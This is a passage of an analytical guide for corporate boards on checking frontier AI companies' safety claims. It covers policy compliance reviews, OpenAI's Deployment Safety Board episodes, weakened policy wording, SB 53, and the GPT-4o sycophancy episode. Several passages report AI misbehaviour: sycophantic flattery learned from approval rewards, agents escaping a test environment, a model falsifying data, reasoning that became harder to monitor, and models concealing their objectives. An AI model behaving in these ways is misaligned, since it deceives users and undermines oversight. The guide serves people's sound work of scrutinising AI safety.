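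Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If individual companies will delay when they find a problem, the case for a coordinated slowdown is weaker. But Meta's delay also weakens the case for rushing, because the company evidently judged that it could wait. An executive who uses Zuckerberg's argument against coordination can't consistently tell the board that competition makes any delay impossible.

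The argument about China is more serious. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead may pass to developers whom no American board, court or regulator can restrain. In January, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

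How much a delay matters depends on its length and on what the company delays. Four weeks is about a seventh of the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, and about a quarter of the smallest. One such delay would leave the United States ahead, but a six-month halt might not, and a series of short delays could add up to one. A company also loses less ground by releasing a model late than by pausing training, because its researchers can continue to build on a model the public hasn't seen. A late release may even slow rivals who train their own models on the outputs of released ones. An executive who cites competition with China to oppose a short delay in a product launch is usually making an argument that applies to a long halt in research.

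Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because rivals who privately agree to hold back products may break competition law. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone, apart from admitting evaluators. OpenAI has gone a little further by setting a limit on how far monitoring may weaken that applies whatever its rivals do.

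Anthropic's position is reasonable for long pauses, because a company that stopped alone for a year would probably fall behind without stopping anyone else. But it doesn't excuse a company from a four-week delay to fix a known fault, and Anthropic's own pauses show that it accepts this. The position also lets an executive support slowing down in public but never do it, by always blaming competitors. A board can test this support by asking management to write down the conditions under which it would slow down: which rivals would have to do the same, how the company would check, and for how long it would match them. Some safety policies already contain clauses about competitors that could serve as a first draft. If an executive can't name any conditions, the directors should ask what other reason there is for not slowing down.

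## Was the safety policy followed?

Directors have to ask whether the company did what its safety policy requires, whether it changed the policy first, and whether the policy is adequate. An executive can truthfully say "we followed our safety policy" even if the company rewrote the policy last week or the policy requires very little. Suppose a policy requires two weeks of testing before a release. A company that tests for only one week has broken the policy, unless it first cut the requirement to one week. The model gets the same amount of testing either way, and even two weeks may be too short.

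*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company kept to its policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. Compliance is probably the easiest of the five assertions to test, because it concerns the past and most of the evidence is written, such as dated approvals.

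### A compliance check, step by step

Companies in finance, aviation and nuclear power bring in outsiders to check whether they follow their own standards. An AI company's board can do the same, with a small team that reports to the directors.

1. List every "must". Copy out each sentence that commits the company to do something, with the deadline and the person responsible. Put every "may" and "as appropriate" on a separate list, because nobody can break those. Vague commitments need breaking down first. Homewood and colleagues take the goal that a safety case should stay accurate after release and turn it into items that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as two named staff who monitor it and a review of the threats every quarter.
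2. Match each "must" to a dated record. The best records are those that people made at the time, such as test reports, approval emails and committee minutes. A statement that management signs afterwards is much weaker. An approval dated the day after a launch is evidence of a breach, even if everybody would have agreed to the launch.
3. Work in the other direction too. List what the company actually did (each release, each trial with outside users, each large training run) and look for the approval. Someone who starts from the approvals will find only the cases in which somebody asked for one.
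4. Sample the records. The checker has to choose the sample, not the team under review.
5. Read the exceptions and waivers. For each, find out who asked, who agreed, which "must" it lifted, when it expires and whether the directors heard about it. If the file is empty after two busy years, ask whether people are writing waivers down.
6. Ask who interpreted the unclear terms. Words such as "severe" or "comparable" can decide whether a requirement applied at all. If somebody settled the meaning after seeing the test results, treat the interpretation as a waiver.

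The sample can be fairly small. If one record in ten is missing or wrong, the chance that 29 records picked at random include at least one bad one is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

If one record in twenty is bad, the checker needs to sample 59 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, so a board can check all of those and sample other records, such as those of staff access to model files or responses to monitoring alerts.

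Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may tidy up their practices just before a scheduled review, or move awkward conversations to channels that leave no trace. Surprise visits help prevent the tidying, but not the move to untraceable channels. But employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they never raised with senior managers.

Management may object that reviews take up staff time and that every reviewer could leak secrets. The risk of leaks is real. Homewood and colleagues cite Benaroch, who counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But most of the steps above need only documents, which a reviewer can read in a locked room at the company's offices.

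Before directors order a check, they should decide what a failure will delay. For example, the company could agree not to release a new model to customers while there is a gap in its process for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Without a rule like this, the company will have to judge how serious the findings are in the middle of a launch, when everyone has a reason to call them minor.

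### Three episodes at OpenAI

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, a joint group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, was supposed to review new models before release. Three episodes from that period involved different statements to different people, but accounts often treat them as one. The evidence for one episode is much stronger than for the other two.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from unsworn interviews that Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, held with insiders for a book on OpenAI that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes.

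Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. They therefore had no false statement to check, and searching the approvals would not have revealed the test. A director could have found it only by asking for a list of every place where people were using the model.

The third episode comes from sworn testimony by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw a recording in which she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had asked Jason Kwon, then the company's general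 counsel, and his account did not match Altman's (Ratnam, 2026, *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*). She sent the model for review.

Murati could test Altman's assertion with one call because he had named his source, who worked for the same company. She didn't have to understand the model or find an independent expert. She couldn't tell from the call whether Altman had lied or had misunderstood his lawyers, but she didn't need to know that to decide that the model should go to review.

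A director could have tested the claim about GPT-4's enhancements just as easily by asking the Deployment Safety Board for its three approvals. On Hagey's account, two of them did not exist, so checking even one at random would have given the director a two-in-three chance of finding the problem.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, so she may have a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes her account of the legal clearance more believable, because she wasn't simply opposed to Altman.

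Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a different version, contending that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If he meant the same model, this conflicts with Murati sending it to review. Molo asked Schizer, the governance expert whom Musk's side was paying, to assume that his version was true. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. That seems right on either version, because a board relies mainly on what it is told to know whether reviews happen.

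Altman rejects the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit sour grapes from a competitor. It could also point to a law firm's review of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, which concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). That conclusion doesn't contradict Murati, because directors can lose trust in what an executive tells them about a safety review without being particularly worried about the product.

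Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity, so a verdict for either side would not have established what Altman told Murati or the directors. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman, who was still chief executive in November 2026.

### Breaches that companies admit or deny

In October 2024, a year after it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had not made clear how and where staff should note changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it might have got slightly better results with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk.

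The missing techniques matter more than the late evaluations, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They are also harder to detect, since only an experienced tester would have noticed them, while anyone could have found the late evaluations by checking the dates. A company that reports its own lapses chooses which ones to include, but a clean report is still more credible from a company that has admitted to small breaches before.

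OpenAI is in an ongoing dispute of this kind. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California's SB 53 requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines the safeguards. By mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It should therefore have assigned twelve tiers, four for each release.

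*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards contained any. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in the year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

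OpenAI's answer is more convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover, than for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may also have assigned all twelve tiers and kept them private. Outsiders can't check this, but a director could email the head of safety and ask for the twelve tiers and when each was assigned.

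xAI, Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as an example of a developer not following through. They add that the draft of xAI's policy had contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's cyber abilities were above them. The final policy came out in August without those thresholds.

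### When the policy changes first

xAI may have had good reasons for dropping its thresholds. A first draft often sets the bar in the wrong place, and a company that learns from its tests should be able to move it. But nobody outside xAI can tell a correction from an escape, because the company did not explain the change.

Small edits can weaken a safety policy as much as large ones. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's policy and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. They found similar edits between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy.

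| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Who reviews decisions | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Risk compared with rivals' models | No provision | Can help justify a release |

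A company that failed to update a safety case could have broken its policy under version 2.0, but might not under version 3.0. The new wording may not have changed how Google DeepMind's staff work, but it leaves fewer possible violations for a compliance check to find. Any director can make this comparison by asking for a marked-up copy of the two versions and looking for each "will" that became "may".

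Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues contrast this change with the unexplained edits elsewhere, because Anthropic published its reasons at length. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence over how the technology develops.

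This is the argument about racing again, and it is stronger for a long halt than for a short delay. Under the old commitment, Anthropic's directors could ask whether the safeguards were adequate and, if not, whether the company had stopped. Now the answer depends partly on how far ahead the company is, and management supplies that estimate. Anthropic did pause some of its riskiest training that summer, so dropping the promise did not mean it would never stop.

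In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the danger for everyone and so limit the benefit of its own safeguards.

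That reasoning has some merit, since holding back one model does little good when attackers can already download a similar one. Other developers have used similar reasoning. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company consider lower safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and that Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

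The trouble is that each company's standard then depends on everyone else's. Suppose five developers in turn release models, each raising the risk of a disaster by 5% over what was already there. Each could honestly call its own addition small. Together they would raise the risk by

1.05⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this slide, but it lets the least careful company decide how far down the others may go. Outside compliance reviews might help here, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, because they would give each company evidence of what its rivals are really doing. At present an executive who wants to use such a clause may be working from rumor.

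A board can't and shouldn't forbid amendments, but it can require that directors approve each one before it takes effect, with a note from management on whether any model now in training or awaiting release would have failed under the old wording. If one would have, the amendment is in effect a decision about that model, and the directors should see the test results before they vote. A simpler rule is to judge every model under the policy in force when its tests began. The same applies to a change presented as a "clarification", such as the one Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

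### How much do the policies promise?

Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, addressing them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion asks whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. On each criterion, a policy scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others reviewed them all.

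| Policy | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

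The hypothetical policy in the bottom row, which copies the best existing answer on every point, would score three times the median. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because banks and power station operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits. Risk analysis has the least, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier models.

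Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. None committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because words like "severe" are too vague to establish when a company has exceeded its limit. Most of these policies also let management make the final decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the "ultimate determination". OpenAI's leadership makes its final decisions, but its policy scored 90% for board oversight because the Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them.

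The scores measure what a company's document promises, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company that promises a great deal will score well even if it does none of it. The scores also don't show whether a threshold is in the right place. Other raters weigh things differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% overall because it also counted research and model cards. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the changes made in February 2026.

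The individual criteria are more useful to a director than the totals. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills, and G42 to a yearly outside audit of whether it complies with its policy. A director at another company can ask why its policy has neither, and management has to answer, though it may have a good reason.

The largest gap is in loss of control, where the median score for safeguards was 6%. Most of the policies described research the company hoped to do. A company could therefore follow its policy completely and still be unprepared for agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July.

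### What SB 53 makes of a false statement

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its policy and bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it did, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that makes a material change to its policy has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That section doesn't require the developer to publish the justification before its next launch, so a board that wants it earlier has to ask for it.

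The ban on false statements has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer must meet both conditions. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes that the company followed its policy, announces it, and turns out to be wrong. The chief executive acted in good faith, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to make the announcement without checking. Dated records and an independently chosen sample would be good evidence that it was reasonable, and stronger evidence than an assurance from the team.

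It is less clear whether the ban covers what executives tell their own directors. The section applies to statements by the developer and does not specify an audience, but a court might decide that a private briefing to the board is not a statement by the developer. A false briefing can still easily lead to false public statements, because the system card and the answers to reporters often draw on the same material.

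Only California's attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025). Breaking the policy and misstating compliance can each bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Amendments to the bill had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

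The fine alone will not deter a large developer. Directors who ignored signs of a breach have more reason to worry about a *Caremark* claim than about the fine. It isn't settled what counts as breaching a policy full of qualifiers such as "may" and "as appropriate". A company could also respond to the law by promising less in its policy.

The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't see these summaries, but a director can ask management for a copy of each.

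Safety claims can also bring a company into court under older laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

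### Who can tell whether a requirement was met?

Much of a compliance check, including the call that Murati made, requires little knowledge of AI. An auditor already knows how to find a missing record, choose a fair sample and notice that an approval carries the wrong date. Similarly, when Microsoft's lawyer attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about the technology, Schizer replied that he did not need to understand it to judge what a nonprofit's board must do.

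The board needs a lawyer to interpret the policy's wording, such as whether "before deployment" includes a trial with a few thousand users in India, or whether a new framework replaces an old one or applies alongside it. The lawyer should not be the one who advised management on the launch, because that person would be checking their own advice.

Neither the auditor nor the lawyer can tell whether a test was adequate. Suppose the policy requires the company to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities when testing it. The auditor finds a report with the right date and signature, and the lawyer agrees that it is the report the clause calls for. But an experienced tester reads it and sees that the model refused a third of the questions and nobody tried again, so the company has not met the requirement.

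Few organizations have all three skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI, and they rate evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI and low on compliance reviews. Law firms are experienced at interviewing staff but seldom know the technology. For the more ambitious reviews, Homewood and colleagues favor pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation group or other specialists. Hiring two firms costs more, and each may assume that the other looked at the difficult part. The board can prevent that by writing one reviewer's name beside each "must" on the list.

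## Do safety and commercial goals coincide?

A company's safety policy covers only some of its decisions. It may specify which tests a model needs, but not how flattering a chatbot should be or how many chips the safety researchers get. Executives often reassure directors about the other decisions by saying that safety and commercial goals coincide. This is true of many decisions but not all, so a director can't test the claim as a whole and has to ask which decisions it holds for and what management did about the others.

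### The case that they coincide

Dario Amodei credits safety with Anthropic's commercial success. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the world needs the same to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments will drop a model that makes up a transaction. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and may stop spending at any time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

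A careful product can also sell well. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused and the only one that tried to dissuade the user (The New Republic, 2026). Staff care about safety too. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

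Anthropic tells investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This gives it a selfish reason to make its rivals safer. Suppose that five developers each have a 4% chance of such an incident in a year. The chance of at least one is

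1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5%

If one developer halves its risk, the total risk falls only to 16.8%, but if all five do, it falls to 9.6%. A company that can raise standards across the industry therefore reduces the total far more than one that improves alone, and a leading company has some power to do this. For example, when Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised to match it.

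The same figures also show a weakness in the case. A developer that pays for better safeguards shares the benefit with four rivals that paid nothing, so each developer has a commercial reason to spend less than would be best for all five.

Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Directors shouldn't make too much of either statement, because companies write the business pages of a prospectus to attract investors and the risk pages to protect themselves from lawsuits. Neither purpose requires them to explain how management chooses when safety and commercial goals conflict. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal company.

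### Sorting the decisions

Safety and commercial goals can coincide or conflict for the same kind of decision. They tend to coincide when the person harmed is a paying customer, the harm appears quickly and everyone can see who caused it. They tend to conflict when any of these conditions is missing, such as when the harm appears years later.

| Decision | When the goals agree | When they conflict |
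|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Customers leave a model that deletes their files | Customers prefer an agent that finishes the job to one that stops to ask |
| Misuse | A criminal uses the model to defraud the company's own customers | A criminal uses it to attack somebody who never bought anything |
| Release date | A recall would cost more than waiting | Outsiders would bear most of the harm |
| User engagement | People come back because the answers help them | People come back because the product flatters them |
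| Refusals | Helping with a crime would damage the brand | A large customer wants something lawful but dangerous |
| Disclosure of incidents | Customers need a warning to protect themselves | Nobody outside knows, and the news would bring lawsuits |
| Compute and staff | The research makes the product more dependable | The research takes chips from paying customers and improves nothing they would notice |

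Safety and commercial goals can conflict even on reliability, where they seem most likely to coincide. In GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to trade off staying within scope against persistence. Pricing can add to the pressure for persistence. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, so an agent that keeps working may bring in more than one that stops and waits for permission.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely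 sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Engagement still matters to a company that sells mainly to businesses, but less. Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home will press their employers to buy it. It also says that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behavior "are not yet fully understood". The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in the free version of ChatGPT. The New Republic reports that she feared the company would copy social media and optimize for engagement.

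The law settles part of the conflict over disclosure. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from the start of 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. Companies still decide how much to tell the public. OpenAI published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack and is now defending a lawsuit over the attack. Executives who have seen this may choose to publish less detail about future incidents.

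### What the usage figures hid in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Within two days users were complaining that it praised almost anything they typed. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model's answers please people at the expense of honesty or usefulness. The updated model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

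OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresh data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward for answers users would mark with a thumbs-up. The rewards in reinforcement learning add up to a single score, so a new one makes the existing ones count for less. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

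Invented numbers show how this can happen. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only quality counts, the honest answer wins by 8 to 6. If approval makes up 40% of the score, the result is

honest: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

flattering: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

and the model learns to flatter. The result flips once approval makes up more than a third of the score, so a modest change in the weighting can produce a large change in behavior.

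OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Khaleej Times reprinted the New York Times investigation as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

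Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed. Its members thought HH felt off because it went too far in keeping the conversation going and validating the user. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some expert testers had said only that the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the formal testers and the tone team were different people. A director could have settled this by asking to read the channel.

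OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because some experienced testers disliked it. It released the update. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's description of this choice. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that the company later admitted the testers "were hinting at something important".

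Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, describes this as a temporary fix. On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised that testers' negative impressions would be enough to block future launches, even when A/B test results look good.

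Better figures of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, for several reasons.

- The test measured approval, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win approval. A model with this fault does better on the test because of the fault.
- A person sliding into a delusion may talk to the chatbot all night and come back the next morning. On a chart of daily use, that person looks like a very satisfied customer.
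- Severe harm is rare. If an update badly harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 100,000 people would include one such case on average, and 37% of such trials would include none. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same rate would mean 5,000 people.
- The harm happens elsewhere. A lost job or a stay in hospital leaves no mark in the usage data.

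The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, The Decoder reports. The April update can't have caused all of these. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Withdrawing the update removed the worst version of the problem, which had started earlier. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing it would require more substantial changes to how developers train models.

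OpenAI has since made ChatGPT safer. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, the blogger varunprajan quotes the Times reporter Kashmir Hill as saying this resulted in "less usage". The two goals conflict here, though perhaps only temporarily, since users who feel manipulated may leave later.

A director can oversee this without designing an A/B test, by asking what the chart would look like if the product were hurting people. If it would look much the same, the board needs other evidence, such as a review of conversations with the heaviest users or a survey of people some months after they started. Someone who has run product metrics for a consumer app can tell directors which of these is feasible, and a clinician can say what to look for.

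### When a safety score is really a capability score

Executives may cite rising scores on safety benchmarks as proof that the company is paying for safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how much such scores prove. The title means presenting an ordinary gain in a model's ability as progress on safety.

They collected the results of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then gave them the single combination of those results that best accounts for the differences between models. This "capabilities score" captured about three-quarters of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two orders matched. The usual formula, when there are no ties, is

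ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the order is exactly reversed.

Several well-known safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which checks whether it can predict common moral judgments. A developer could raise both scores by training a bigger model without doing any safety work. But resistance to jailbreaks did not reliably improve with capability, and more capable models did worse on the measure of weapons knowledge because they knew more about building weapons.

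*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tests honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. This supports the 2024 result, though it isn't independent confirmation.

A general ability can produce a real safety gain. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave reasoning models more time to think before answering. Many kinds of attack then succeeded less often, although the models had no special training against them. Some attacks still worked. A safety score that correlates highly with general ability can therefore reflect a real improvement, but the company would probably have got that improvement anyway, so the score is poor evidence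 that it sacrificed anything for safety.

The study's correlation also can't show whether more computing power or more safety training helped, because newer models usually get both. A newer model can also improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another. GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often in Apollo's tests than its weaker predecessor did, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. A board that saw only the falsification result would conclude that safety was improving along with the product.

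Directors can ask for a chart that plots each safety score against general capability and includes the company's older models. The results worth examining are those that improve more than capability alone would predict and those that get worse. An alignment researcher should read the chart, because a model can score well by concealing its objectives. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models have become better at this, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

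### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It also promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for this work.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Most of these sources were anonymous, but their account is consistent with Leike's public statement.

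That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This was a different promise, which covered a share of all the company's fast-growing computing power but counted safety work by any team, including work that mainly made products easier to sell. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

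Under the original wording, OpenAI also promised less than it seemed to. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 in the first year and tripled its use every year after that. The team would get 20 units in total, or five a year for four years.

| Year | Company's use | Team's use | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
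| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |

These figures are invented, but they show that a company could have kept the promise as worded while using 0.5% of its computing power for the work.

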